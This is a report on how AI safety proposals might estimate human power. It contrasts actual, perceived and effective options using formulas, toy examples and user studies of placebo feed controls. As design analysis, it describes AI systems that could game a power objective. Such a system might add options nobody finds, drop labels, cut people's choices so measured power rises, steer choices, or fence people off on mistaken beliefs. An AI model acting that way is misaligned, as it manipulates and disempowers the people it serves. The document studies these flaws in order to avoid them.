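# Perceived versus actual options in estimates of human power

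## How human power is estimated and where beliefs enter

In this report, human power means a person's ability to bring about things she might want. Some AI safety proposals would have an AI system estimate this power for the people its actions affect, and avoid actions that reduce it or concentrate it among a few people. These estimates can be wrong when the options people believe they have differ from the options they actually have.

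Suppose an AI system that manages a town's services introduces on-demand buses, home repairs, a clinic that takes bookings at night, and evening classes. A few months later, most residents say they have more choice than before. One company supplies all of these services and can cut off any resident from any of them on any day. Did the residents' power increase?

An estimate of the power of a town's residents depends on which goals the estimator counts. It could count the goals residents can in fact reach, the goals they believe they can reach, or the goals they would reach by acting on those beliefs, and these three totals can differ.

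### From goals to bits

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) starts from a *world model*, which is the estimator's representation of the states the world could be in, the actions open to each person and to the AI in each state, and the probabilities of what follows. A *goal* is a state of the world, or a set of states, that a person might want to bring about. For example, "the resident has seen a doctor by Friday" covers every state in which that is true. An *option* is a goal together with a course of action open to the person that would bring it about. A booking button that never leads to an appointment is therefore not an option to see a doctor, even if the menu lists it as one.

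The estimator makes no guess about which goals a person has at the moment. Heitzig and Potham argue that human goals change and that behaviour does not pin them down, so they have the AI run through a wide set of possible goals and work out, for each, how the person would fare if she wanted it. Call the result C(g): the probability that she reaches goal g, discounted a little for every step of delay. Her individual power is then

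I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ

where the sum runs over all possible goals. The logarithm puts the result in bits. Someone who can reach any one of k goals for certain has log₂ k bits, so each doubling of her reachable goals adds one bit.

The exponent ζ (zeta) controls how much reliability counts. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), which describes an earlier version of the design, shows its effect with two small calculations. Both leave out delay, count only the outcomes of the choice itself, and set ζ to 2. A person who can pick either of two certain outcomes has a sum of 1² + 1² = 2, so her power is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. If she instead chooses between two coin tosses, one landing on outcome A or B and the other on C or D, she can reach each of the four outcomes with probability one half. The sum is then 4 × (1/2)² = 1, so her power is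 log₂ 1 = 0 bits, the same as if she had a single certain outcome and no choice. With ζ at 1, the coin tosses and the two certain outcomes would both score 1 bit.

Heitzig and Potham derive the requirement that ζ exceed 1 from an axiom: shifting probability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one should raise power. The particular value 2 rests on a softer argument from symmetry. With k possible outcomes, full control gives log₂ k bits. If chance picks among them evenly whatever the person does, the formula gives (1 − ζ) log₂ k, and only ζ = 2 puts this case exactly as far below zero as full control is above it. This is a reason of convenience, and a different ζ would change how an estimator ranks a few dependable services against many flaky ones. (Negative power is possible in the 2025 version. The 2026 version requires that whatever state a person is in already satisfies at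 least one of her possible goals, which keeps I at zero or above.)

### From one person to many, and from now to later

To combine individuals into an aggregate, Heitzig and Potham use

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ·I)

summing over people. The parameter ξ (xi), always positive, sets the aversion to inequality. Take ξ = 1 and two residents with 1 bit each. Their terms are one half and one half, the sum is 1, and P is 0. If the first resident loses her last choice and drops to 0 bits, her term alone becomes 1. The sum then exceeds 1 however much power the second resident gains, so P falls below zero and no gain of his can repair it. A larger ξ extends this protection. Whenever k is at most 2^ξ − 1, taking one person from 1 bit to 0 outweighs any gains by k others who started at 1 bit, so at ξ = 2 three people's gains are not enough.

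Away from the bottom of the scale, one person's gain in options can offset another's loss, but the gain must be larger. Heitzig and Potham calculate that, with ξ at 1, offsetting the loss of one option by a person with many takes at least two new options for someone with as many, or at least five for someone with twice as many.

They build the aggregate this way because their main worry is disempowerment. They do not want an AI system to be able to improve its score by making a few people very powerful and the rest less so, and they link the protection of a person's last choice to the idea of minimal individual rights. They also concede that some of the axioms may look extreme. P rises, if only slightly, with every individual's power, so the formula does not penalize one person's gain in itself. Concentration lowers P only through other people's losses. In the town, if the estimator misses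 those losses because the residents' options look intact, the estimated P does not fall.

P describes a single moment, but the reasons for or against a new menu of services mostly concern its later effects. The *downstream shift* of an action is how much it is expected to change people's later power, compared with not taking it. Heitzig and Potham combine P over all later times into one long-term figure, with extra weight on bad periods and bad turns of chance, and have the AI favour actions that lead to a higher figure. They also sketch a permissibility rule with a slightly different baseline, which allows an action if expected later power is at least as good as today's level held constant. The two baselines can give different results. For example, if the town's old bus operator is going bankrupt anyway, an action that offsets only part of the resulting loss of power has a positive downstream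 shift but fails the constant-power rule.

There is little evidence so far that such a calculation produces sensible behaviour. Heitzig and Potham trained a robot in a small simulated grid, with one human's power as its only objective. The human was stuck behind a locked door. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and stepped out of the way. Because the grid had only one human, the weighting of less powerful people against more powerful ones played no part.

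### Empowerment as channel capacity

An older measure in the same family does without goals. In 2005 Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment*, proposed to treat the link between what an agent does and what it later senses as a communication channel, and to ask how much information the agent could send itself through the world. Their definition is

E = max MI(A; S′)

where A is the agent's action or sequence of actions, S′ is its later sensor state, MI is mutual information (the number of bits that one quantity reveals, on average, about the other), and the maximum runs over every possible way of choosing actions. Information theorists call this maximum the channel capacity. Applied to a person, it asks how much of what she did could be read off from the state she later finds herself in. If nothing she does makes a difference she can sense, the answer is zero.

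Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) show in *Empowerment*, an introduction to the subject, that when chance plays no role, E reduces to the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the person can reach. E therefore agrees with I for k certain outcomes. The two measures differ for the coin tosses, where she can influence what happens but cannot guarantee any particular outcome. An observer who sees outcome C knows that she chose the second coin, so her action carries a full bit and E is 1, while I at ζ = 2 is 0.

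Channel capacity is also calculated as if the person could select any action, while I depends on a forecast of how she will behave. Heitzig and Potham prove that for a fully rational person in a one-step choice, with each outcome as a separate goal and ζ at 1, I is never smaller than E. The inequality no longer holds once the person makes mistakes. They conclude that an AI maximising E would keep adding choices beyond what anyone could use, and would have no reason to tell people how it will respond to them, because its calculation doesn't include human beliefs.

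The definition of empowerment took the agent's perception into account from the start. Klyubin and colleagues give the example of a neurosurgeon who can see that a patient is able to make a particular neuron fire. This control is real from what they call a "god's eye view", but it adds nothing to the patient's empowerment if she never perceives the effect. A later paper, *Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008), separated an "objective" version, computed with full information about the state of the world, from a "subjective" one limited to information the agent has received through its own senses.

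Actual and perceived empowerment can differ by as much as the measure allows. Suppose one button turns a lamp on and another turns it off, with even odds as to which is which. Calculated from the actual wiring, the buttons' capacity is 1 bit. For someone who doesn't know the wiring, the capacity is 0, because each button seems equally likely to turn the lamp on or off. Salge and colleagues report that, in general, knowing less about the current state can lower average empowerment but never raises it. They add that an agent's calculation of its own empowerment is strictly an approximation, skewed by the quality of its world model. An agent whose model is wrong rather than just vague can overestimate its empowerment as easily as underestimate it.

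### Four places where beliefs enter

An estimate of human power depends on the person's beliefs about the world, other people, and the AI, and on the estimator's own world model.

A resident who doesn't know that the clinic takes night bookings will not make one, so a forecast of what she would achieve if she wanted a doctor at midnight has to account for what she doesn't know. In most of their formulas, Heitzig and Potham assume that everyone can see the state of the world. In the supplement to the 2025 paper, they also model people who cannot. Each person acts on a memory of past observations, from which she infers what state she is probably in. The formula for her chance of success averages over those same inferred states. If the estimator gives her the wrong initial beliefs, the error therefore directly affects the power figure as well as the forecast of her behaviour.

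Much of what anyone can do depends on other people and on guesses about how they will act. A driver keeps to the right because she expects oncoming traffic to do the same, and she can reach most places by car only if that expectation is correct. Heitzig and Potham distinguish what a person expects others to do, which shapes her actions, from what the estimator expects them to do, which determines whether her actions work in the estimate. A resident who counts on neighbours to share a night bus will set out for the stop whether or not they come, but she will get home only if they do.

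A person's beliefs about the AI can greatly change her estimated power, even when the AI's plans stay the same. Suppose an AI can perform task A or task B, a person might want either, and she has two buttons. If the AI has committed to doing A when she presses the first button and B when she presses the second, and she makes no mistakes, she has 1 bit of power. Now suppose the AI privately plans the same responses but tells her nothing. Heitzig and Potham model her as expecting the worst response that the AI has not ruled out, so both buttons look equally bad and she presses one at random. Each task then has probability one half, the sum is 2 × (1/2)² = 1/2, and her power is −1 bit, lower than the 0 bits she would have if the AI did A without asking. They adopt this pessimistic assumption to give the AI a reason to make commitments and do not defend it as realistic psychology.

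The estimator's world model differs from the other three because it can make the figure wrong even when the people concerned hold no false beliefs. Heitzig and Potham warn that training could produce "convenient" but inaccurate world models, and so "wishful thinking", especially about how humans behave. This is one reason they want the AI to maximise human power only softly, leaving some probability on actions that score less well. The list of possible goals is another weak point because the figure depends on how finely someone divides it. Two reachable services count as 1 bit of power, but if each is listed in eight colours, the same two services count as 4 bits. Heitzig and Potham suggest treating every state in the world model as a possible goal. This removes the separate list, but the result still depends on how finely the model divides the world into states.

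In the town example, the estimate depends most on whether the world model includes the company's ability to shut off its services. If a resident could reach four goals for certain before the menu of new services arrived, she had 2 bits of power. The menu adds four more goals, and a world model that ignores the possibility of a shutoff gives log₂ 8, or 3 bits. If the model includes an even chance that the company shuts off the new services before she uses them, the squared probabilities of reaching each goal sum to 4 + 4 × (1/2)² = 5. This gives about 2.3 bits, so about two thirds of the gain is lost. If the menu has also replaced the old services, so that all eight goals are subject to the same shutoff, the sum is 8 × (1/2)² = 2, or 1 bit. She then has half the power she started with, though she may still tell a survey that she has more choice than before.

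## Actual, perceived and effective options

In the town example, the same formula gave one resident 3 bits or 1 bit of power, depending on whether the world model included the company's ability to shut off its services. An estimator can take the probabilities in that formula from the world, from the person's beliefs, or from what happens when she acts on her beliefs.

### Three probabilities for each goal

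Take one person and one goal g, and leave delay aside. Let Pr stand for probabilities in the world as it really works, including what other people and the AI will in fact do, and let Pr_b stand for the probabilities the person believes. A plan is a rule for what she does at each step. Her three chances of reaching g are then

actual(g) = the highest Pr(g | plan) among all plans open to her

perceived(g) = the highest Pr_b(g | plan) among all plans she believes are open to her

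effective(g) = Pr(g | the plan she would follow if she wanted g)

The actual chance is the one she would have if a perfectly informed adviser advised her. The adviser knows how everything works and every present fact, such as the code of a lock, but not how a future coin toss will land. Her strength, her money and other people's behaviour still limit her, but her ignorance does not.

The perceived chance is how likely she thinks she is to achieve g with the best plan she can think of. The effective chance is how likely she is to achieve g when she pursues it without the adviser, guided by her beliefs and habits. The formula for individual power I converts each set of chances into a number of bits, so one person has actual, perceived and effective power.

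Effective power can never exceed actual power. The plan a person would follow is one of the plans open to her, so it cannot be better than the best of them. If she picks among several plans at random, her chance of success is an average over those plans, which also cannot exceed that of the best one. This holds for every goal, and I rises with each goal's probability of success, so it holds for the total too. Perceived power can be higher or lower than actual power, because a person can be wrong about how the world works.

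### Four buttons

Suppose a machine has four buttons and can produce four outcomes. A woman presses one button once. Only the four outcomes count as goals, and ζ is 2.

| Situation | Perceived (bits) | Effective (bits) | Actual (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every label is correct and she believes the labels | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| The buttons give four different outcomes, but she knows of only one button | 0 | 0 | 2 |
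| The labels name four outcomes, but every button gives the same one | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Two labels are swapped and she believes the labels | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Every label is correct, but she thinks each button works only half the time | 0 | 2 | 2 |

If the labels are correct, she can reach each of the four outcomes for certain, so her actual, perceived and effective options all come to log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If she knows of only one button, her perceived and effective options fall to one outcome, or 0 bits, although the adviser could still point her to the other three. If every button gives the same outcome, she believes she has 2 bits but has 0, and the adviser cannot help her.

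The swapped labels are the least obvious case. Suppose the outcomes are A, B, C and D, and the labels for C and D have been swapped. If she wants A or B, she gets it, but pressing the button marked C gives her D, and pressing the one marked D gives her C. Her effective chances of getting each outcome when she wants it are therefore 1, 1, 0 and 0, which sum to 2, or 1 bit. Her perceived and actual totals are both 2 bits. Someone who surveyed her beliefs, inspected the wiring and compared only those two totals would find perfect agreement and miss that she gets the wrong outcome whenever she wants C or D.

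In the last row she is too pessimistic. She gives each button a one-half chance of working, so the sum is 4 × (1/2)² = 1 and her perceived power is 0 bits, below both of the other figures. Her doubts don't reduce her effective power as long as she still presses the right button. If they stopped her from pressing any button, she would reach none of the four outcomes, and her effective power would collapse while her actual power stayed at 2 bits.

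Heitzig and Potham make a similar distinction within their own measure. For each possible goal, they calculate how good each action looks to the person, predict from this what she will do, and then calculate how likely that behaviour is to succeed. Only the chance of success enters the power formula. The prediction combines habit with noisy choice, in which she is more likely to choose actions that look better to her. They call the result "informationally and cognitively constrained effective autonomous" power, and apart from discounting for delay, it is an estimate of effective power. They deliberately model the person as expecting the worst of the AI, so the value she assigns to an action is not quite her perceived chance of success.

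### Objective, subjective and true empowerment

Researchers who study channel-capacity empowerment have encountered the same three-way split. In *Active Inference*, Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026) distinguish *objective* empowerment, calculated from the environment's true probabilities, from *subjective* empowerment, calculated from the agent's beliefs about those probabilities, as Klyubin and colleagues also do. Wilson and colleagues would prefer to use *true* empowerment, meaning what the agent can actually do, but they have no operational definition of it, so they work with quantities they can compute.

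Objective and subjective empowerment correspond to actual and perceived power, except that they count distinguishable results where I counts goals. True empowerment corresponds to effective power only in part. Wilson and colleagues give two reasons why it should differ from what the plain formula yields. One is that agents have mistaken beliefs, and here the match is good. The other is that agents have preferences. An agent that wants something will leave unused most of the actions that channel capacity allows for. Their example is a footballer with the ball in front of an open goal. He could send the ball anywhere, but he wants to score, so only one action is left and they count his empowerment as smaller. (They call this reduced quantity "actual" empowerment, which is a different thing from actual options.)

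A footballer facing an open goal does not lose effective power, because the measure is based on what he would achieve for each aim he might have. If he wanted to pass the ball back to his own goalkeeper, he would succeed. This seems the better treatment for human power, since otherwise a person would lose power simply by making up her mind. Wilson and colleagues note that if they took an agent's actual preferences into account, a cheese-loving agent in their experiment would have zero empowerment throughout, because it would only ever do one thing.

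Measuring the information that passes from what a person wants to what she gets would not fill the gap, as the swapped labels show. She gets D whenever she wants C, and C whenever she wants D, so an observer can work out her wish from the outcome without error. With four equally likely wishes, the information is the full 2 bits, yet half the time she gets something she did not want. A definition of effective power has to compare the outcome with the goal, and channel capacity is defined without goals.

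The paper's experiment simulates an agent in a T-shaped maze. The agent can go left, right, or down to a cue. One arm holds cheese and the other an electric shock, with even odds, and the cue shows which arm has the cheese. Both arms are traps. Once inside, the agent observes the same thing forever, whatever it does. The agent plans only one step ahead. At the start, left and right are interchangeable for the agent because each offers an even chance of cheese or shock, so it has two distinguishable actions and 1 bit of empowerment. In a trap, it has 0 bits. After it visits the cue, its three actions lead to three different, predictable observations, which gives it log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits.

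Wilson and colleagues take this as support for the idea that exploring increases empowerment, but the demonstration is narrow. They set the agent's beliefs about the maze to the true probabilities, so subjective and objective empowerment coincide by construction, and the experiment doesn't test what happens when an agent is wrong about its options. The rise in empowerment also depends on how finely one divides the observations. In the standard software version of the maze, which has 24 distinct observations, empowerment is already at its maximum before the agent looks at the cue, which is one reason they built a smaller maze.

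The maze is more informative when power is calculated from goals, here "get the cheese", "get the shock" and "look at the cue", one step ahead. At the start, the agent's effective chances of achieving them are one half, one half and 1, which sum to 1.5 and give about 0.58 bits of effective power. After it looks at the cue, all three chances are 1 and its effective power is 1.58 bits. Its actual power was 1.58 bits all along, because an adviser who knew where the cheese was could have sent it straight there. Looking at the cue added one bit of effective power without changing the maze.

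### Having a plan and knowing which plan it is

Logicians have studied a version of this problem that uses guarantees instead of the probabilities in the formulas above. Alternating-time Temporal Logic is a formal language for claims such as "this agent has a strategy that will open the safe, whatever the others do". Its original form covers only agents who can see the whole state of the world. In 2002, Wiebe van der Hoek and Michael Wooldridge added statements about knowledge, but some odd claims were true in the extended language.

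Jamroga and Ågotnes, in *Constructive Knowledge*, illustrate the problem with the example of a safe. A banker sets its code. A robber who doesn't know the code can enter the vault and type one. The right code opens the safe, and a wrong one shuts the vault door with the robber inside. He would succeed every time if he followed the rule "if the code is 00000, type 00000; if it is 00001, type 00001; and so on", but he can't follow it because the vault looks the same to him whatever the code is. The rule still counts as a strategy in the 2002 logic, which therefore implies that the robber can open the safe, and even that he knows he can.

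The usual fix is to allow only *uniform* strategies, which prescribe the same action in situations the agent cannot tell apart. This rules out the rule above, but it isn't enough. Suppose the banker has set the code to 23087. "Type 23087" is a uniform strategy that works. The robber knows that some strategy of this kind works, but he still can't open the safe because he doesn't know which one.

What he lacks depends on where one puts the words "she knows". Jamroga (2004), in *Using Multiple Models of Reality*, separates three claims in a chapter based on joint work with van der Hoek. Here F is a uniform strategy, [F]g means that F guarantees g, ∃F means "there is an F such that", and K means "she knows that":

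- ∃F [F]g: there is a strategy that guarantees g, whether or not she is aware of it.
- K ∃F [F]g: she knows that there is such a strategy.
- ∃F K [F]g: there is a particular strategy that she knows guarantees g.

Philosophers call the knowledge in the second line *de dicto* and the knowledge in the third line *de re*. A passer-by who thinks the safe is a solid block of steel satisfies only the first line. The robber during the banker's lunch satisfies the first two, and the banker satisfies all three.

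A card game in Jamroga's thesis shows that a person can know he has a winning move without knowing which move it is. The deck is an ace, a king and a queen. The ace beats the king, the king beats the queen, and the queen beats the ace. The player and his opponent each get one card, and the player may keep his card or trade it for the one left over. In every deal, exactly one of the two moves wins. If the player holds the ace, he should keep it against a king and trade it against a queen, but he cannot see his opponent's card. If both deals are equally likely, his effective chance of winning is one half, while his actual chance is 1.

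Jamroga and Ågotnes build their own logic around the *de re* reading. They call it constructive knowledge, after the mathematicians who accept that a thing exists only when someone has shown how to construct it. An agent constructively knows that she can reach g if a single strategy works in every situation she can't rule out. If each of those situations has a winning strategy but no single strategy works in all of them, she doesn't have the ability in this sense.

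Constructive knowledge is a stricter standard than effective power in one respect. Suppose the robber has a groundless hunch that the code is 23087. He types it and the safe opens, so opening the safe was among his effective options, even though he didn't know the code. If he acts on the same hunch after the banker changes the code, he will fail and go to jail. An estimate based on a single moment would give the lucky robber as much power as the banker. Averaging his success over all the codes he cannot rule out removes most of the effect of luck, so estimates of anyone's effective power should use that average.

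Knowing only that a winning strategy exists barely improves a person's immediate chance of success. If the robber thinks all 100,000 five-digit codes are equally likely, his chance of opening the safe on one attempt is one in 100,000, about the same as that of the passer-by who sees a block of steel. Over a longer period, the knowledge matters more because it gives the robber a reason to look for the code, which the passer-by lacks. A resident who knows that her town has a night clinic, but not how to book, is in the robber's position, though the information she needs is much easier to find.

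Someone other than the person acting may also hold the knowledge. Jamroga and Ågotnes mention a company whose staff carry out a plan worked out by hired consultants. They also describe a gang of robbers who can pool what they know if they can talk beforehand. If they can't talk, each has to pick out the same winning plan and be sure that the others will pick it too. Suppose five people each know a different digit of the safe's five-digit code and its place. Alone, each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of opening the safe, but together they can open it if they can communicate. If someone cuts off their communication, they lose this option even though the safe hasn't changed.

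### Which of the three deserves the name power

Philosophers distinguish power over other people from the power to do things. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, describes *power-to* as the capacity to undertake a broad range of actions, and cites the political philosopher Peter Morriss among others. This description does not settle whether a robber who does not know the combination to a safe has the capacity to open it. Morriss distinguishes *epistemic* abilities, which a person has given what she knows, from *non-epistemic* abilities, which she would exercise if she happened to make the right movements. The robber has only a non-epistemic ability to open the safe.

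Perceived power is the easiest of the three to rule out. A prisoner who wrongly believes that his cell is unlocked has no more power than his neighbour, and the woman whose buttons all do the same thing has none, however the buttons are labelled. Beliefs about one's options matter for other reasons, since they affect what people attempt and how free they feel.

Choosing between actual and effective power is harder, but the example of the banker and the robber mostly favors effective power. Suppose the goals are "the safe is open" and "the safe stays shut". Standing at the keypad, both men could bring about either one if they made the right movements, so each has 1 bit of actual power. The banker's effective power is also 1 bit, while the robber's is practically 0. The banker is more powerful almost entirely because he knows the code, which a count of actual options leaves out. Similarly,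 anyone with a keyboard could log in to any account by typing the right password, so an estimator that counted actual options would treat every resident of the town as having control of the company's systems. A good deal of power rests on secrets, and such an estimator could not detect when that power is concentrated.

Bales mentions a kind of disempowerment that supports the same conclusion. As organisations deploy AI in more places, the world might become so complex that people struggle to understand it and to shape what happens. This could occur without anyone removing a single option. People's actual power could even be rising, since with a perfect adviser they might be able to do more than ever. But their effective power would be falling, and that fall is the disempowerment Bales describes.

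A familiar argument for trusting the better-informed party's model over the person's own can be illustrated by a small child whose house has a fence at the top of the stairs. She doesn't understand what the fence is for and thinks it only takes something away. Suppose she could reach eight things in an afternoon, one of them at the bottom of the stairs. By her own beliefs she has 3 bits of power without the fence and log₂ 7, about 2.8 bits, with it. Her parents know that without the fence she runs, say, a 30 per cent risk of a fall that would put all eight out of reach. On their figures the sum without the fence is 8 × 0.7² = 3.92, which gives just under 2 bits, so the fence increases her power, but an AI that worked from her beliefs would take it down.

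The argument works against perceived power but not against actual power, though people who use it often write as if a more accurate model of the world were enough. A perfectly informed adviser who told the child where to put each foot would get her down the stairs safely every time. Her actual power is therefore 3 bits without the fence and 2.8 bits with it, so an AI that maximised actual power would take the fence down too. The parents' knowledge of the stairs and of how the child behaves justifies the fence, and both are needed to estimate her effective power. The parents can use the same calculation to decide when to remove the fence. Once the child can learn to use the stairs safely, teaching her raises her effective power to 3 bits, which is more than she has with the fence.

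The case for the better-informed model is weaker with adults, because it is often unclear who is better informed. An AI may know more than a resident about the failure rates of boilers but less about her street, her job or her neighbours. Wilson and colleagues point out that researchers can get the true probabilities directly in small simulations but usually can't in large, complex environments. Errors in an AI's world model therefore affect its estimates of effective power, and an AI with false beliefs about danger could put up fences everywhere and record each one as a gain. This is a reason to tell people about a danger rather than fence it off, since telling them lets them correct their own mistakes or point out the AI's.

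The strongest reason to prefer effective to actual power is the difference in how an AI would act to maximise each. The woman in the earlier example knows of only one of the four buttons. Telling her about the other three raises her effective power from 0 to 2 bits and leaves her actual power at 2 bits. An AI that maximised actual power would gain nothing by telling her, but it would gain 0.32 bits by adding a fifth button she will never hear of, since log₂ 5 is about 2.32. It would also gain nothing by correcting a pair of swapped labels, and if labels cost money, it would do better to stop printing them. A town run by such an AI could fill up with services that no resident ever finds, while the estimate of the residents' power kept rising.

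Heitzig and Potham found this defect in channel-capacity empowerment. They made their own measure depend on a model of human decision-making so that an AI would have reason to share information and label its buttons properly.

If the estimator looks only one step ahead, effective power undervalues people who are ignorant now but could easily find out. Looking further ahead avoids this, because finding out is an action that a plan can include. If the agent in the maze could plan two steps, it would visit the cue and then go to the cheese, and its effective chance of getting the cheese would be 1 from the start. Similarly, a resident who doesn't know the clinic's number but would ask a neighbour has the clinic among her effective options, after a short delay. Her ignorance reduces her power only where she would not think to ask, or where nobody would tell her.

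A more serious difficulty is that effective power depends on a person's habits and reasoning as well as on her circumstances. Suppose a resident's clinic has closed and she has been told about a working one across the road, but she keeps walking to the old one out of habit. Her effective chance of seeing a doctor is low, yet in ordinary speech people would probably say that she has the power to see one and fails to use it. For an AI that is supposed to look after people's ability to reach their goals, effective power is the more useful measure, because it gives the AI a reason to remind her about the working clinic. But it also gives the AI reasons to change people as well as their surroundings.

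Heitzig and Potham accept this. In their model a person's rationality can vary with her situation, which they note gives the AI an incentive to choose situations in which she reasons better. Clear explanations and enough time to think would help her do so, but so would having fewer options to consider. Suppose a woman faces four unmarked buttons and presses one at random. She has a one in four chance of getting what she wants, so the sum of squared probabilities is 4 × (1/4)² = 1/4, or −2 bits. If the AI marks all four buttons, she has 2 bits. If it removes two and marks the others, she has 1 bit. Marking all four scores highest, but if explanations took the AI a lot of effort or time, it could remove half of her choices and her measured power would still rise by 3 bits.

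## Illusory choices and the control people report

A resident who sees eight entries on the town's menu of services may have fewer real choices than she thinks. Several entries may lead to the same result, or the menu's layout may already determine which one she will pick. The entries may also all work but differ only in ways that nobody cares about.

### Sham options, steered choices and near-duplicates

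A *sham option* is presented as a choice but makes no difference to the outcome. Suppose the clinic's app has an "urgent" button and a "standard" button, and both put patients on the same waiting list. A resident who believes the labels thinks she has 1 bit of power over how soon she is seen, but she has 0. An inspector could detect this by pressing each button and comparing the waits.

The same inspection would not reveal a *steered choice*, in which the alternatives are real but the selection is settled in advance. Suppose an AI system that plans residents' journeys offers four bus routes and always highlights route A. A resident who chooses route C does travel by route C. But if 98 in 100 residents accept the highlighted route, whoever decides which route to highlight also decides how most of the town travels.

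How much power the residents lose depends on whether the highlighting also sways people who want a different route. If it only sways people with no preference, a resident who wants route C still takes it, and her effective power is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If it also diverts half of those who want B, C or D, the sum is 1 + 3 × (1/2)² = 1.75 and her effective power is 0.8 bits. Effective power therefore falls when steering overrides people's preferences, but not when it only influences people who have none. Channel-capacity empowerment is 2 bits in both cases because it ignores how the person behaves.

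*Near-duplicates* are options that differ only trivially, like the earlier services listed in eight colours each. If the estimator lists each colour as a separate goal, one boiler in twenty colours counts as log₂ 20 ≈ 4.3 bits. This follows from Heitzig and Potham's neutrality axiom, which says that power depends only on how many goals a person can reach and with what probability, not on which goals they are. Twenty colours of one boiler therefore count for as much as twenty trades a person could train for.

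Heitzig and Potham warn that misspecification or manipulation can distort the list of possible goals, because some goals come in many more variations than others and some are much broader than others. Under their remedy of counting every state of the world model as a goal, the formula for a single choice, with ζ at 2 and no discount for delay, reduces to

I = log₂(1 + Σ p²)

where p is the chance that she ends up in a given later state if she aims for it, and the 1 stands for the state she is already in. For the boiler, this formula can give three different results:

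- If the model has a single state for "boiler installed", she has log₂ 2 = 1 bit.
- If it has twenty states, one per colour, and she can pick the colour, she has log₂ 21 = 4.4 bits.
- If it has twenty states but the fitter brings whatever colour is in the van, each p is 1/20 and she has log₂ 1.05, or 0.07 bits.

So whoever decides how much detail the model records can raise or lower the figure without changing the boiler. In the 2025 version of their design, Heitzig and Potham advised against using single states as goals, partly because the resulting list of goals would cause problems when someone refined the world model.

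Their treatment of human error limits the inflation a little, because people make more mistakes with longer menus. Heitzig and Potham put the best length at roughly (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1) entries, where β measures how reliably the person picks what she wants. With β at 3 and ζ at 2, that is about 19 entries, so an AI would have a reason to list nineteen colours but not a thousand. Offered twenty, the person would get the colour she wanted about half the time, and the menu would still count as 2.4 bits.

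Weighting the goals looks more promising. Heitzig and Potham mention that the plain sum could be replaced by one that weights each goal by how likely the person is to have it, as a way of letting an AI learn about people's actual goals. If the twenty colours shared the weight of one boiler, splitting the boiler into colours would add almost nothing. But someone would then have to judge which differences matter to people, and the measure was meant to avoid that kind of judgement.

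Near-duplicate options mislead the estimator more than the resident, who probably doesn't think that a choice of twenty colours gives her twenty ways to heat her house. The experiments on what people believe are about sham options and steered choices.

### Sham options and the feeling of control

Kristen Vaccaro and colleagues gave people control settings for a social media feed, some of which worked and some of which behaved randomly. In both an interview study and an online study, reported in *The Illusion of Control* (2018), viewers were more satisfied with a feed that had controls, whether or not the controls worked. When the feed didn't match the setting, people often blamed themselves, so waiting for complaints may not reveal sham options.

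In Vaccaro's earlier experiment, a slider that was supposed to adjust how popular the posts in a feed were, but in fact shuffled them, raised satisfaction by about 1 point on a 7-point scale. The effect shrank in a larger experiment that Vaccaro also worked on. Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025), in *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*, had 762 adults from a probability sample of the US population browse a Twitter feed for 60 seconds. Some had no setting, some had a slider that filtered posts by their number of likes, and some had a placebo slider that shuffled the feed and showed a different seventh of it at each position. The largest difference in satisfaction between any two groups was 0.13 points on the 7-point scale. That difference was between people with a working slider and people with a shuffled feed and no setting, so it did not involve the placebo group.

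Reported control changed a little more, but only among people who used the slider, and just 64 of the 226 people given the placebo did. Hsu and colleagues estimate that using the placebo raised the probability of feeling in control from 8 to 12 per cent. The estimated effect of using the working slider was no larger, and for both sliders the plausible range includes no effect. People with real control over the feed were therefore no more likely to report it than people with the placebo. But few people in either group felt in control, so the placebo did not create a widespread illusion of control.

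The results of the two experiments may have differed because the original interface showed ten posts at a time. Moving the slider brought up new posts even when it didn't select them by popularity. The slider then gave people only sham control over popularity, but it was an actual option for seeing more posts, which may explain some of the extra satisfaction. In the newer experiment, people could see more posts by scrolling.

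Hsu and colleagues also ran follow-up experiments with regular Twitter users, which yielded data from 123 people. Satisfaction again barely differed between conditions. This time, people who had a slider and never used it also gave higher ratings for control, although they were no more satisfied. Hsu and colleagues suspect that some people took "I felt in control" to mean that they could have changed the feed, and others that they had changed it. Only the first reading is about perceived options, so a survey that uses this sentence mixes two quantities.

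Sham options can be more serious outside the laboratory. Hsu and colleagues cite Facebook's privacy settings as an example. Users who chose "Friends Only" believed they could keep their data from outsiders, but the company still shared it with third-party apps that their friends used. A lawsuit and a $5 billion settlement followed.

### Choosing among identical things

According to older research on gambling, sham options should almost automatically inflate people's belief in their own control. In 1975 the psychologist Ellen Langer reported that people who had picked their own lottery ticket were more reluctant to part with it than those who had been handed one. Textbooks cited this as proof that choosing creates an illusion of control.

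In *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* (2021), Klusowski, Small and Simmons expected to confirm that choosing gives people an illusory sense of control, but they mostly found no such effect in 17 experiments with 10,825 participants. In one lottery, 794 people either chose three numbers from 1 to 6 or had a computer assign them. The choosers rated how likely they felt they were to win at an average of 5.49 on a 9-point scale, and the others at 5.45. In another lottery, 399 people could bet any part of 50 cents on a single number, and choosers and non-choosers both bet 21 cents on average.

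The chocolate experiment most resembles the sham options in the town. Experimenters told participants that four identical-looking chocolates might differ in flavour, but all four were plain dark chocolate. Some of the 301 participants chose one and the rest received one at random. On a 9-point scale, the choosers predicted a satisfaction of 6.03 and the others predicted 5.94. After eating, the two groups reported 7.11 and 7.00 respectively. Neither difference between the groups was statistically significant.

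When choosers did feel luckier, Klusowski and colleagues traced this to beliefs people held before they chose. Suppose three tickets have equal odds, and 30 per cent of people wrongly believe that the middle one is more likely to win. If they can choose, all of them take it. If tickets are assigned at random, only a third of them get it. So 30 per cent of choosers and 10 per cent of people assigned a ticket think theirs is more likely to win, even though choosing changed nobody's beliefs.

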